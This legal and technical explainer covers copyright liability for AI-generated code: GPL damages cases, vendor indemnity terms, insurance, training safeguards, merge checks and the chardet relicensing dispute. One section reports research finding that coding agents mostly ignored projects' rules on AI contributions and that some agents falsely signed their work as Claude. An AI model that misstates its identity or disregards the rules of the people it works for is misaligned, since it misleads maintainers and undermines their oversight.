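The court awarded €500,000 for economic losses, €150,000 for Orange's profits and €150,000 for moral harm, partly because the source code didn't mention Entr'Ouvert's name. It also ordered Orange to pay €60,000 in legal costs. A 2021 ruling had already awarded €150,000 because Orange had profited unfairly from Entr'Ouvert's work. The damages from both rulings total €950,000, consistent with the figure of over €900,000 in DLA Piper's *Wake-up call for open source users* (2024).

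Damages against the employer should be lower than those against Orange. Lasso was a complete library that was crucial to the product, and Orange knew that it needed a commercial licence. Entr'Ouvert had also quoted prices, including €80,000 per processor and €250,000 for later projects. The owner of 36 copied lines would have much less evidence of a lost sale unless it also sold commercial licences.

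### Whether buyers can demand the source code

People other than the code's owner may also have a claim. Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that promotes open-source software, bought a Vizio television that contained Linux and other GPL software, and sued Vizio in California in October 2021 as a customer. It argues that the GPL is a contract between Vizio and the programmers, and that buyers can enforce the contract because it is meant to benefit them. Software Freedom Conservancy is seeking the source code and no money.

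The case has survived Vizio's main attempts to end it. In December 2023, the court held that federal copyright law doesn't override the contract claim (DLA Piper, 2024). In February 2026, it sent the case to trial because the parties disputed facts about the licence's purpose. According to Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source*, the trial will also address a separate argument that Vizio promised to supply the code through a menu on the television.

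Vizio won a narrower point in *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2025). The Orange County Superior Court held that GPL-2.0 doesn't require a manufacturer to let people reinstall changed software on a television and keep the television working. The license does require the manufacturer to make the source available so that people can change it and use it elsewhere. Baker Botts notes that Software Freedom Conservancy calls the ruling irrelevant because it never claimed a right to reinstall the software and keep the television working.

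Software Freedom Conservancy's *Delay in start of Vizio trial* reports that the court took a January 2026 trial date off its calendar. The parties then expected a trial in August, but Software Freedom Conservancy now lists it for "late 2026", so it remains undecided whether buyers can demand the source code.

Even a win for the nonprofit might not help the employer's customers much. Vizio deliberately chose Linux for its televisions, whereas the employer didn't know its product contained GPL code, so it can argue that it never agreed to a contract that customers could enforce. GPL-2.0 treats distributing the program as acceptance of its terms, but distribution is less convincing evidence of acceptance when the distributor doesn't know the program is there.

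Copyright owners in the leading GPL cases have obtained money, orders to stop distribution, and settlements in which firms agreed to publish code. The French court did not order Orange to publish its source code, and Entr'Ouvert had not asked it to. In 2010, a New York court ordered Westinghouse Digital, which had stopped defending a BusyBox case, to pay $90,000 in damages and hand over the infringing televisions, but did not order it to publish its code.

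The Vizio case is important because an order to publish source code is a natural remedy when a firm breaks a promise to supply it. In an ordinary infringement case, the firm can remove the copied code, so a court can stop the infringement without ordering publication. The employer is therefore unlikely to have to publish its whole product over one copied function. If Software Freedom Conservancy wins, the risk of such an order will rise mainly for firms that knowingly ship GPL software.

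### Claims against each party

The table assumes that copyright protects the matching lines, that the assistant copied them and that fair use doesn't apply. It covers US law.

| Party | Direct infringement | Liability for someone else's infringement | Claim based on the licence as a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Disputed, and depends on who makes the copy and whether the weights contain one | Unlikely after *Cox* unless it encouraged copying | Weak if it didn't need or accept the licence |
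| Tool vendor | Disputed, but stronger for a hosted agent that chooses what to copy | Contributory liability is unlikely, and vicarious liability requires control and a direct financial benefit | Weak for the same reason |
| Employer | Yes, once it distributes the product without meeting the GPL's conditions | Yes, for infringement by employees as part of their jobs | Possible, but weaker if it didn't know about the GPL code |
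| Programmer | Possible if they take part in the distribution | Unlikely without intent | Unlikely |
| Customer who only runs the product | Unlikely | Unlikely | None, but the customer may want to bring one |
| Reseller | Yes, if it distributes copies without meeting the conditions | Unlikely without intent | Weak if it didn't know about the GPL code |

If the employer finds the match before releasing the product, it probably owes the GPL project's owner nothing and can still replace the function. If it has already sold the product to 200 customers, the owner's best claim is against the employer for direct infringement. If the owner registered the copyright in time, a court could award $750 to $30,000 in total for ordinary infringement, and possibly legal fees. Otherwise, the owner would have to prove its losses or the employer's profits from the 40 lines.

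The copyright owner could add the vendor as a defendant, arguing that the vendor's servers made and delivered the first copy. Showing that the vendor infringed wouldn't by itself excuse the employer's sales. Whether the employer can pass the cost on to the vendor depends on their contract.

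## Checking what a vendor's indemnity covers

If the owner of the GPL-2.0 project sues over the 40-line function, the employer's contract may require the tool vendor to run the defence and pay for it. GitHub, OpenAI and Anthropic all make this promise, called an indemnity, to business customers. An indemnity moves the cost of a claim to the vendor, but the employer remains liable. Any judgment or order to stop selling the product still binds the employer, and if the vendor doesn't pay, the owner can collect from the employer.

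### How an indemnity works

Software vendors usually promise two things. They defend the customer, which means hiring lawyers and running the case, and they pay what the customer ends up owing. Law Insider's *Microsoft’s Indemnification Clause in Online Subscription Agreement* finds both promises in Microsoft's contract. Under the Austrian version of Microsoft's general customer agreement, a claim goes through four steps:

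1. The customer promptly notifies Microsoft of the claim in writing.
2. Microsoft takes control of the defence and any settlement.
3. The customer provides the help and information Microsoft asks for, and Microsoft repays its reasonable out-of-pocket expenses.
4. Microsoft pays the final judgment or an approved settlement.

Suppose the project's owner writes to the employer, which agrees to pay $30,000 and then asks Microsoft to reimburse it. Microsoft could refuse because it had neither prompt notice nor control of the settlement.

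Law Insider explains that Microsoft wants control of the defense because it owns the software in dispute, while the customer has no incentive to defend it. That reasoning fits generated code less well, because Microsoft doesn't own the assistant's output and the employer has its own product to protect. The vendor might also prefer to fight for a ruling that helps its other customers when the employer would rather settle and replace the function.

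Many contracts cap what each side can owe the other. Microsoft's customer agreement caps this at the previous 12 months' fees for a subscription, but exempts Microsoft's duty to defend customers. Without that exemption, a firm paying $20 a month for each of 50 programmers would reach the cap at $12,000, which wouldn't pay for much of a lawsuit. GitHub originally limited its promise for Copilot to $500,000 or a year's fees, whichever was greater. According to GitHub's *Updates to Customer Terms*, it dropped the dollar limit in March 2023, including for existing business customers.

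If Microsoft can't resolve a claim that its own product infringes, it may replace the product with an equivalent or end the customer's licence and refund unused fees. It won't pay for use that continues after it has told the customer to stop. Neither a replacement assistant nor a refund would remove the 40 lines from the employer's product.

### Who has no indemnity

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools, as they stood on February 12, 2026. Two researchers independently sorted the clauses by ownership, responsibility and liability, data use, and delegated use. The providers generally gave users rights in the output but left them responsible for checking that it was correct and lawful. GitHub, for example, required Copilot users to make sure that suggestions didn't infringe anyone's rights. Anthropic's consumer terms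 limited its total liability to $100 or the amount the user had paid, whichever was greater.

Some of the documents required the user to protect the vendor. Cursor's users had to defend its maker, Anysphere, against claims arising from unauthorised use, violations of law or other people's rights, or content they submitted. JetBrains' clause was broader and covered claims about a user's inputs and outputs. If the GPL project's owner sued both JetBrains and a user over generated code, the user might have to pay for JetBrains' defence as well. Replit's users had to cover any loss that their use of the platform caused the company.

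The study is a useful guide to public terms, but it draws on different kinds of documents. For Anthropic, it used the consumer terms, which don't apply to business customers. For Amazon, it used a 2023 service-level agreement for CodeWhisperer, an earlier coding assistant, and such agreements normally deal with reliability. Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* lists Google among the companies that protect customers against claims over AI output. That promise wouldn't normally appear in the general terms of service that Treude examined. A firm that uses Cursor or a Google or Amazon tool should therefore check its own business agreement.

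Treude also found that the terms treat whatever an agent does as the user's own act, however little the user supervised it. This is reasonable when a programmer reviews each suggestion, but harder to defend when an agent changes six files at once, because the programmer can't tell from reading the code that 36 lines match a public project.

Free plans generally don't include indemnity. Microsoft's customer agreement covers only products it provides for a fee, and its older Microsoft Online Subscription Agreement excludes free ones. Paid individual plans may not include it either. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, GitHub's general terms of service make users responsible for defending GitHub against claims about their conduct. The employer therefore needs to know which account the programmer used, because the firm's business subscription probably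 doesn't cover the 40 lines if they came from a personal account.

A firm that downloads an open-weight model and runs it itself usually has no vendor obliged to defend it against an infringement claim. Many such models are released under the MIT or Apache-2.0 licence, both of which disclaim liability. Getting a model through a large vendor doesn't necessarily change this. SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) notes that some third-party models in Microsoft's catalogue remain "Non-Microsoft Products" under their own licences.

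### Microsoft and GitHub Copilot

The terms that apply depend on where and when the employer bought Copilot. GitHub's *Customer Terms* lists the Generative AI Services Terms for firms that buy directly from GitHub. Firms that bought Copilot Business or Enterprise from GitHub before March 5, 2026, stay on older Copilot terms until they renew. Firms that buy through Microsoft have a Microsoft agreement instead.

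GitHub says the new terms include all the commitments in the old ones. The old terms extended any defence in the customer's main agreement to Copilot's suggestions, as ConductAtlas' *Third Party Claims Defense Applies to Copilot* shows, but didn't create a duty to defend on their own. According to Microsoft's *Summary of Changes*, the company removed its separate Copilot terms in June 2026 because GitHub's new terms were similar.

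Microsoft's promise about output is called the Customer Copyright Commitment. It extends Microsoft's duty to defend customers to claims based on their "use or distribution" of output from covered products. Microsoft's *For Online Services* attaches five conditions:

- The customer didn't disable or evade the content filters or other safety systems while producing the output.
- The customer doesn't modify, use or distribute the output in a way that it knows, or should know, is likely to infringe.
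- The customer had the right to use the material it put into the product.
- The claim isn't about a trademark.
- For products with adjustable safety systems, the customer has made the settings Microsoft requires.

Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires Copilot customers to set the similarity filter to block suggestions that match public code or, if they allow those suggestions, to comply with the licences that Copilot cites. GitHub's own terms accepted only blocking from June 2023 until September 2024. They then began to refer to Microsoft's page instead, so older advice may be out of date.

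The option to comply with cited licences is of little use for a closed-source product. If Copilot's log cites GPL-2.0 for the 40-line function, an employer that keeps its source closed loses the indemnity. It can keep the indemnity only by following the GPL, and then it has little need for it. The indemnity is more valuable for copies that the filter misses, possibly including the 36 renamed lines, because then there is no cited licence to follow.

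Agents make this condition harder to apply because Copilot's cloud agent reports matches but doesn't block them. An employer that had turned on blocking could argue that it had met the condition. Microsoft could answer that a GPL project was listed in the agent's log, so the employer should have known that distributing the code was likely to infringe. The employer is safer if it reads the log and treats every cited licence as binding.

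Missing a condition may leave the employer worse off than having no cover. Microsoft classifies output as customer data, and its customer agreement requires customers to defend Microsoft against claims that their data hosted in its services infringes. The Customer Copyright Commitment suspends that duty for output only if the customer meets every condition. If Microsoft were also sued, an employer that had switched off the filter might have to pay for Microsoft's defence as well as its own.

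When the employer asks Microsoft to defend it, the employer has to prove that it met the conditions. It needs dated records of how the filter was set when the assistant wrote the function, because a screenshot of today's settings doesn't show that.

Firms that build their own coding tool on Azure OpenAI must do more to be covered. They must instruct the model to avoid copyright infringement, test the tool for copied content, keep a report of the results, and turn on filters that detect protected code and attempts to bypass the safeguards. If a firm lets the code filter check output after users have seen it, any code the filter flags isn't covered unless the firm complies with the cited licence.

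Berry (2025), an analyst who follows Microsoft's licensing, judged that few customers would meet the conditions for the company's copyright protection. That is plausible for Azure but probably too pessimistic for Copilot's line suggestions, where the main technical requirement is one setting.

GitHub used to offer no indemnity for previews of unreleased features. Since July 9, 2025, it has indemnified business customers with a GitHub Customer Agreement or a Microsoft volume licence for previews and their output, without a cap (GitHub, *Defense of third-party claims added for volume licensing customers*, 2025). A month later, GitHub limited the use of previews to evaluation and excluded "external distribution". If that restriction also covers the output, GitHub could object to defending a firm that sold a product containing code from a preview.

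The terms also change often. SAMexpert found that in June 2026, Microsoft deleted a paragraph confirming that the commitment covered Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, and left the deletion out of its list of changes. Copilot Studio was still covered because another page provided for it. Microsoft generally lets existing customers keep their product terms until renewal and gives them six months to adopt new settings for existing products. An employer should still save copies of all the relevant pages when it buys or renews, because it may have to show what it agreed to.

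### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI defends API customers, who use its models in their own software, against claims that their use or distribution of output infringes someone's intellectual property. It also defends ChatGPT Enterprise customers, according to ConductAtlas. OpenAI's *Service Terms* exclude cases in which the customer or its users knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to infringe, and cases in which the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant citation, filtering or safety features. An employer that turns on citations but never reads them could therefore lose its cover.

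Another exclusion, which is a bigger problem for programmers, applies if the output "was modified, transformed, or used in combination with" products or services that OpenAI didn't provide, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *API and Enterprise IP Indemnification Carve-Outs*. Nearly all generated code ends up in a program that OpenAI didn't write, so the exclusion, read literally, would remove most of the cover for code. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's express promise to cover distribution. A customer could argue that the exclusion applies only if the change or combination caused the infringement, but it would be better to have OpenAI confirm this in writing before a dispute. Treude notes that OpenAI also excludes beta services from its indemnities.

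Anthropic's commercial terms, as ConductAtlas captured them in May 2026, cover claims that a customer's authorised use of the services, or the resulting output, "violates any third-party intellectual property right". An older version, quoted in Law Insider's *Claims Against Customer Sample Clauses*, listed only patents, trade secrets, trademarks and copyright. Both versions also cover claims about the data Anthropic used for training. This matters less to the employer than the cover for output, because a rights holder who objects to the training would normally sue Anthropic.

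When Anthropic introduced this indemnity, it excluded customers' changes to the output and combinations with other technology, according to Mondaq. It also excluded claims arising from the customer's prompts, prohibited uses or wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* notes that the commercial terms don't apply to consumer accounts.

| Vendor | Customers covered | Claims covered | What the customer must do | Main exclusions |
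|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot under Microsoft's commitment | Business and Enterprise plans | Use or distribution of output | Block matching code, or follow the cited licences | Infringement the customer should have known about, trademark claims |
| Microsoft Azure OpenAI | Paying business customers | Use or distribution of output | Turn on filters, instruct the model, and test for copied content | The same |
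| OpenAI | API and Enterprise | Use or distribution of output | Use the relevant citation, filtering and safety features | Infringement the customer should have known about, modified or combined output, beta services |
| Anthropic | Commercial customers | Use of the service, including its training data, and output | Follow the terms of use | Modified or combined output, prohibited uses and misconduct, in the terms as first issued |

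### Applying the wording to a copyleft claim

An ordinary GPL lawsuit alleges copyright infringement, as in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, so it should count as an intellectual property claim. All the promises in the table cover copyright claims. Coverage is less certain if the owner or a buyer sues only for breach of contract, as Software Freedom Conservancy has done in the Vizio case. A vendor could argue that a buyer's contractual right to source code isn't an intellectual property right.

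It is less clear whether an indemnity covers claims about missing copyright notices. These claims arise under Section 1202, which is part of US copyright law, so Anthropic's phrase "any third-party intellectual property right" probably includes them. Microsoft's customer agreement may not, because it covers claims that a product "directly infringes" a copyright or other proprietary right, and removing a notice is a separate violation. Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment refers more broadly to "intellectual property claims", which gives the customer a better argument for coverage.

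The indemnity mostly doesn't cover a demand to publish the employer's source code. Microsoft promises to pay the amount of a judgment or settlement, and publishing code isn't a payment to the project's owner. If competitors could then copy the product, the employer would bear the loss. The vendor also controls the settlement negotiations, and could agree to a settlement that includes a promise to publish the code. The employer should therefore ask for a clause that requires the employer's consent to any such term.

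The employer also pays for rewriting the code. Microsoft promises to repay the cost of helping with the defence, such as collecting documents for its lawyers. That promise doesn't cover programming, testing, a recall or lost sales. Microsoft may replace its own product if that infringes, but this doesn't extend to the employer's invoice-matching software.

Whether customers can edit the output without losing the indemnity depends on the contract. GitHub's early Copilot terms excluded claims about code that differed from a suggestion, but GitHub deleted that exclusion in September 2023. Microsoft's customer agreement still covers its products only if they are "unmodified" and "not combined with anything else", but the better reading is that ordinary edits to output don't end the cover. Applying those words to output would make the Customer Copyright Commitment almost worthless for code and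 would conflict with the commitment's own conditions, which prohibit only modifications that the customer knows, or should know, are likely to infringe. OpenAI excludes modified output, so its customers have less protection.

Edits can also make it harder to prove that the assistant wrote the code. If the programmer renamed the variables and changed four lines, the vendor could say that the programmer had copied the code directly from the project. The employer's best evidence would be a record of the prompt and the assistant's original output.

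The employer's knowledge of the match is the most serious obstacle to cover in the running example. If the employer knows about the match and ships the function anyway, Microsoft and OpenAI can both refuse to defend the employer. A search for matches can end the cover by giving the employer this knowledge. Searching before release is still the better choice, because both vendors also exclude infringement that the customer should have known about, and a search lets the employer remove the function while that is still easy.

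### What the employer would pay

Suppose the employer sells the product to 200 customers before it learns of the match, and the project's owner then sues in the United States. The defence costs $150,000, the case settles for $30,000, and the employer spends $25,000 to rewrite the function, test it and send customers an update. These illustrative sums total $205,000.

| Situation | Vendor pays | Employer pays |
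|---|---|---|
| The employer met every condition | $180,000 | $25,000 |
| The same, but a cap of $12,000 applies | $12,000 | $193,000 |
| The employer ignored a GPL match in the assistant's log | Nothing | $205,000 |
| The employer spent $10,000 on lawyers and settled before telling the vendor | Nothing | $65,000 |
| The employer found the match before release and spent $2,000 on a rewrite | Nothing | $2,000 |

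Defence costs make up nearly three-quarters of the $205,000. In a claim over one short function, the vendor's duty to defend may therefore be worth more than its promise to pay the settlement, especially if the owner registered the copyright too late to claim statutory damages. The duty is valuable even if the claim is weak, because the employer would otherwise have to pay lawyers to defeat it.

If the employer kept selling the old version for six months after the complaint and the settlement rose to $50,000, the vendor could refuse to pay the extra $20,000 because the employer knew about the problem during those sales. Costs outside the indemnity can also be much larger than those it covers. If the function were in 50,000 devices and updating each one cost $10, the employer would have to pay $500,000 itself.

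The Copilot lawsuit doesn't test these promises to customers, because the programmers sued the companies that made Copilot, not a firm that used it.

### Insurance

A firm's own insurance may fill some of the gaps, but the standard US general liability policy excludes copyright infringement unless it is in the firm's advertising, so the policy doesn't cover a function copied into a product. Since January 2026, insurers that use standard forms from the data company Verisk have also been able to add an exclusion for generative AI.

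Technology errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in a firm's software and services, is more likely to include copyright claims over code. Policies differ, so the employer should check for exclusions for AI-generated content, open-source licences and infringement the employer knew about before the policy began. Liability insurance generally covers claims by other people, not repairs to the firm's own product, so it probably wouldn't cover the $25,000 for rewriting.

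The insurer and the vendor may both want to control the defence, and an insurer can refuse to pay for a settlement it didn't approve. The employer should notify both when the project's owner first writes, before admitting anything or making an offer.

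## Preventing copied code and repairing it once found

Neither the vendor's indemnity nor ordinary insurance is likely to pay for rewriting the 40-line function, so the employer saves most by keeping copied code out of its product. Model developers can reduce copying during training, and employers can check code before they accept it. If a copy gets through, the employer can remove it, comply with the licence, buy a different licence or rewrite the code.

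### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to prevent copying is to leave copyleft code out of the training data, as The Stack v2 and the stricter Common Pile tried to do. Some mislabelled copies of such code still get through their filters.

A model trained only on permissively licensed code can still copy that code without the required notice. Training only on public-domain code would avoid this problem, but in *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique*, Hanmongkolchai (2025) knew of no model of reasonable quality trained that way.

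Strict filtering also leaves less code to learn from. In Hanmongkolchai's tests on 105 Python editing problems, Comma, which was trained on the Common Pile, solved 9% at the first attempt, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 58%. Much of the gap must have other causes, since Comma has only 7 billion weights and wasn't trained to follow instructions.

Authors can also opt out of The Stack by using the "Am I in The Stack" tool to check whether the dataset includes their code and ask for its removal. Hanmongkolchai notes that removal isn't instant and doesn't change versions already published. It also has no effect on models that developers have already trained, and copies in other people's repositories may remain.

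Deduplication works on any dataset, whatever its licences. In a 2021 study of ordinary text, Katherine Lee, Daphne Ippolito and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated data produced memorized text about ten times less often. But removing identical files doesn't catch a function that programmers have pasted into many different files. Developers also have to look for near-duplicate passages, because models can learn a text from slightly altered copies.

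### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can change the finished model. Let $A$ be the training procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one example. For every set $S$ of possible models, the procedure must satisfy

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 0.1, adding one example can make a given result at most about 1.11 times as likely, ignoring δ. This limit rises to about 2.7 times with ε = 1 and about 22,000 times with ε = 10, which is hardly a guarantee.

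To achieve this, the developer calculates a separate gradient $g_i$ for each example, shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$, and adds random noise before updating the weights:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{L}\left(\sum_{i} \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i \rVert / C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right).$$

Here $L$ is the number of examples in a typical batch and σ sets the amount of noise. With $C$ = 1.5, a gradient of length 6 shrinks to a quarter of that length, so an unusual function can't move the weights far in its own direction.

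*Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* tested differential privacy on six code models with 1.3 to 13 billion weights. The researchers trained each model further on 1,346 Python files from 25 GitHub projects, once normally and once at each of three privacy settings (ε = 0.1, 1 and 10). They then gave the models 50 tokens from the training files and checked whether they wrote the next 50. Differential privacy substantially reduced memorization for every type of snippet, including licences, documentation and code. The models became slightly worse at predicting text, but they wrote working code as well as before and sometimes better. Training time and energy use didn't change significantly.

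The noise may reduce performance more when a model is trained from scratch. The researchers went through a small dataset six times, which encourages memorization, so the noise may have helped by preventing it. Models take in copyleft code mostly during initial training, which uses a much larger dataset.

Duplicates also weaken the guarantee of differential privacy, because it covers one example at a time. If a function occurs in four examples, ε is effectively multiplied by four, and the factor for ε = 1 rises from 2.7 to about 55. A developer should therefore remove duplicates before relying on this method.

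### Checks and records before merging

The employer can't control how a vendor trains its model, but it can control what its programmers merge into the product's main code. *DevLicOps* (Sharma, Wright and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 60% of organisations had no formal process for assessing AI-generated code. In another, only 68 of 574 developers had any formal training in copyright law or the legal implications of using code models.

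Sharma and colleagues advise firms to decide in advance which licences they accept, tag AI-generated code for review, and set stricter rules for a product's core modules. They also list practices for preserving a vendor's indemnity, including never modifying generated code, but acknowledge that such practices may be feasible only in very restricted settings.

A similarity scan works best as an automatic check that blocks a merge until someone has dealt with every serious match. It should replace variable names before comparing code, or it could miss a function like the employer's.

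The firm should also record the tool, the model version, the filter settings, the full prompt and the unedited output. It may need these records to investigate a match or to claim on an indemnity, and an investigator can use the model version to repeat the request. Prompts can contain confidential material, so the firm should restrict access to the records.

### What open-source projects require

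Open-source projects also risk receiving copied code, because they accept code from strangers. The Linux kernel accepts only code compatible with GPL-2.0. Under the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, a human must review all AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the kernel's licence and take full responsibility for it. That person also signs the Developer Certificate of Origin, which states that they have the right to submit the code, and an AI agent may not sign it for them.

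These rules make clear who is responsible, but they don't require a similarity scan. A contributor can sign in good faith without knowing that the model copied the code.

The kernel's record of AI use has also become less complete. Contributors originally had to name the model in an "Assisted-by" tag. In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, removed the model's name from the tag, calling it free advertising that added little or no useful information. In October, kernel developers proposed dropping the tag. Only about 10% of 18,533 recent changes carried it, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), although developers believed that AI use was much more common. The documentation no longer mentions the tag.

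According to an LWN article quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, and they suggested explaining this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. The cover letter isn't part of the code's version history, so someone investigating a match years later would have to find it in the mailing-list archive.

For a broader survey, *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) searched the 2,000 most popular GitHub repositories for rules on AI contributions and found them in 245. They added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations and classified all 281 by hand.

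| Rule | Share of policies |
|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI-generated code | 83.3% |
| Forbids AI-generated code | 14.9% |
| Requires a high level of human involvement | 67.3% |
| Requires contributors to disclose AI use | 48.8% |
| Makes the contributor accountable | 43.4% |

The disclosures rarely contain enough information to investigate a match. Of 122 specific disclosure requirements, 40 covered the tool's name and only nine covered the model version. Requests, a popular Python library, even has a policy that contributors should remove tags that credit a model as co-author.

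Many of these rules respond to low-quality contributions, but some projects have restricted AI code for licensing reasons. In 2024, the operating system NetBSD presumed AI-generated code to be "tainted" and required written approval for it. The emulator QEMU began declining such code in 2025 because contributors couldn't establish its copyright and licence status well enough to sign the Developer Certificate of Origin. That reasoning is consistent, but a ban works only if contributors admit to using AI or reviewers can recognise AI-generated code.

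The Godot game engine project presumes that changes under 15 lines are trivial and says that such small changes generally can't be copyrighted. This rule is convenient for reviewers but legally unsafe, because Google lost on the copyright claim over the nine-line rangeCheck function.

### Whether coding agents follow the rules

A project's rules on AI contributions have little effect if the coding agent never reads them. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave four agents 106 issues to fix in 49 projects that had such rules. Excluding projects whose tools loaded the rule automatically, the agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs without a reminder.

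In projects that ban AI contributions, no agent refused the work in any of 118 valid runs. When the researchers put the text of the ban into the agents' instructions, Codex with GPT-5.5 refused in 3 of 30 runs and the other agents never refused. After an agent broke a ban, the researchers told it which rule it had violated and asked it to fix the submission. Agents withdrew their code in 13 of 117 such cases.

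Agents more often followed rules that added a step, such as disclosing their use of AI. Unprompted, they disclosed it correctly in 17% to 40% of runs, depending on the agent. Quoting the rule raised this to between 60% and 77% for three agents, but the fourth stayed at 20%. Some agents built on OpenAI or DeepSeek models falsely signed their work as Claude. Newer agents may do better, but a firm shouldn't depend on a model to report its identity or to stop when it should. The coding tool can record which model it is running, and the merge check can block code whether or not the agent follows the rules.

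### Options after a confirmed match

If a copy gets through these checks, the employer has four options.

| Option | What it takes | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the function | The product can do without it | A minor feature, or one that a properly licensed library can replace |
| Comply with the licence | For GPL-2.0, release the whole work under the GPL with its source | The product is already open source |
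| Buy another licence | Agreement from everyone who owns copyright in the function | One person wrote the function, or the project sells licences |
| Rewrite it | New code based on what the function must do | The function is short and other designs would work |

Buying a licence for a single function may be easier than it sounds, because even if a project has hundreds of contributors, its version history could show that one person wrote all 36 lines.

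### Clean-room rewriting

Clean-room rewriting lets developers reproduce an existing program's behaviour and show that nobody copied its code. One team studies the original and writes a specification of what it does. Another team, which has never seen the original, writes new code from the specification. Compaq used this method in 1982 to clone IBM's BIOS, the basic software that starts a PC (Willison, 2026, *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*).

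A clean room keeps the programmers writing new code away from the original. Copyright law doesn't require this separation, but it makes copying less likely and is evidence of independent work. Altai used a similar method to rewrite OSCAR.

Coding agents can do this in hours instead of weeks or months, according to Willison, but they weaken the separation. An agent that starts in an empty folder without access to the original can still reproduce parts of it from memory, because the original was in its training data. If the specification describes each step of the original in order, with its names and constants, the new code may also follow the original's structure, even if the second model has never seen the original code.

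Hanmongkolchai tested the technique, also called a "Chinese wall", as a possible solution. A strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read each editing task and added comments to the code explaining what to change. A weaker model, chosen because its developers had paid some attention to the licences or sources of its training data, then made the changes. The weaker model saw the task and the commented code but nothing else that Gemini wrote. Each model made 20 attempts at each of the 105 problems, with detailed and with brief instructions. The table shows the share of attempts that passed all the tests.

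| Editing model | Detailed, alone | Detailed, with Gemini's comments | Brief, alone | Brief, with Gemini's comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 9.1% | 21.2% | 7.7% | 17.1% |
| StarCoder2 Instruct | 35.1% | 42.1% | 26.0% | 34.7% |
| Phi-4 | 54.7% | 68.7% | 49.6% | 55.3% |

Phi-4 with Gemini's comments did better than Gemini alone, which passed on 57.7% of attempts with detailed instructions and 53.6% with brief ones. But Microsoft hasn't disclosed Phi-4's training data, so the model with the best result may have been trained on the original code. Comma, which has the best-documented training data, performed worst at programming even with help.

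The benchmark measured whether the edits worked but didn't test whether the method reduced copying. Gemini could pass on memorized details through its comments, and Comma's data may include mislabelled copyleft files. The method is therefore a reasonable precaution for a short function, but using it doesn't prove that the code was created independently.

### The chardet dispute

In March 2026, Dan Blanchard released version 7.0.0 of chardet, a popular Python library that detects the character encoding of text. He had used Claude to write it from scratch, and he kept the name and programming interface but released it under the MIT licence. Mark Pilgrim had released the original under the LGPL in 2006, and Blanchard had maintained it since 2012. Blanchard had long wanted a more permissive licence, partly because the LGPL kept chardet out of Python's standard library.

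Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence. Willison quotes him as arguing that a "complete rewrite" made no difference because the maintainers had ample exposure to the old code, and that using a code generator "does not somehow grant them any additional rights".

Blanchard admitted that he knew the old code well and that there had been no strict separation. But he called clean-room work "a means to an end, not the end itself" and said the goal was code not derived from the original. He had started in an empty repository without the old source code and told Claude not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code. He reported that the plagiarism detector JPlag found a maximum similarity of 1.29% between version 7.0.0 and the previous release, and 0.64% between 7.0.0 and version 1.1. Earlier releases were mostly 80% to 93% similar to one another.

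The figures are good evidence against wholesale copying, but 1.29% of a 5,000-line program would still be about 65 lines, so it matters which lines match. Low similarity also doesn't rule out adaptation. In *The relicensing of chardet*, Corbet (2026) points out that a translation of chardet into the programming language Lisp would score very low, yet most people would agree that it derived from the original.

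Claude was also not fully separated from the old code. Willison found that it had looked at one existing file, a list of character sets and their properties. He also thought Claude had very likely learned from chardet during training.

Even so, Blanchard has the stronger legal argument on the evidence so far. Someone who has seen a program can still write a different one, and Pilgrim would need to identify protected code that survived. Richard Fontana, who helped write GPL-3.0 and LGPL-3.0, said he knew of nobody who had done so and saw no basis for requiring the LGPL. The licensing lawyer Heather Meeker thinks this is probably right (*The Chardet Controversy*). *You never actually own a project* takes Pilgrim's side.

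Some of the anger over chardet was about its name. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* argues that the library's value lay in the trust attached to that name, which wasn't Blanchard's to relicense. Releasing a new library under a different name would have caused less trouble, but that objection concerns trademarks and community expectations rather than copied code.

Blanchard later replaced the MIT licence with 0BSD, which doesn't require a notice, to avoid the question of whether anyone owns copyright in AI-written code. According to FSFE's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026), code written entirely by a model probably has no copyright in the United States or most of the EU. Nobody could then attach licence conditions to it. A firm that rewrites code with AI may avoid the original author's copyright but have no copyright in the new version.

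### Repairing the 40-line function

The employer's product is closed source, so complying with GPL-2.0 isn't practical. If the function matches customers' payments with invoices, as in the earlier example, and the project's owner doesn't sell licences, the employer should rewrite it. Meeker warns that clean-room rewrites undertaken only to avoid copyleft usually cost more than they save, because the firm has to maintain its own version of the project. Maintenance is a much smaller concern for 40 lines than for a whole library.

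Asking the assistant to rewrite the function until the scanner stops flagging it would be the wrong approach. The result could still be an adaptation of the original, and the log would show that the firm tried to disguise the copying.

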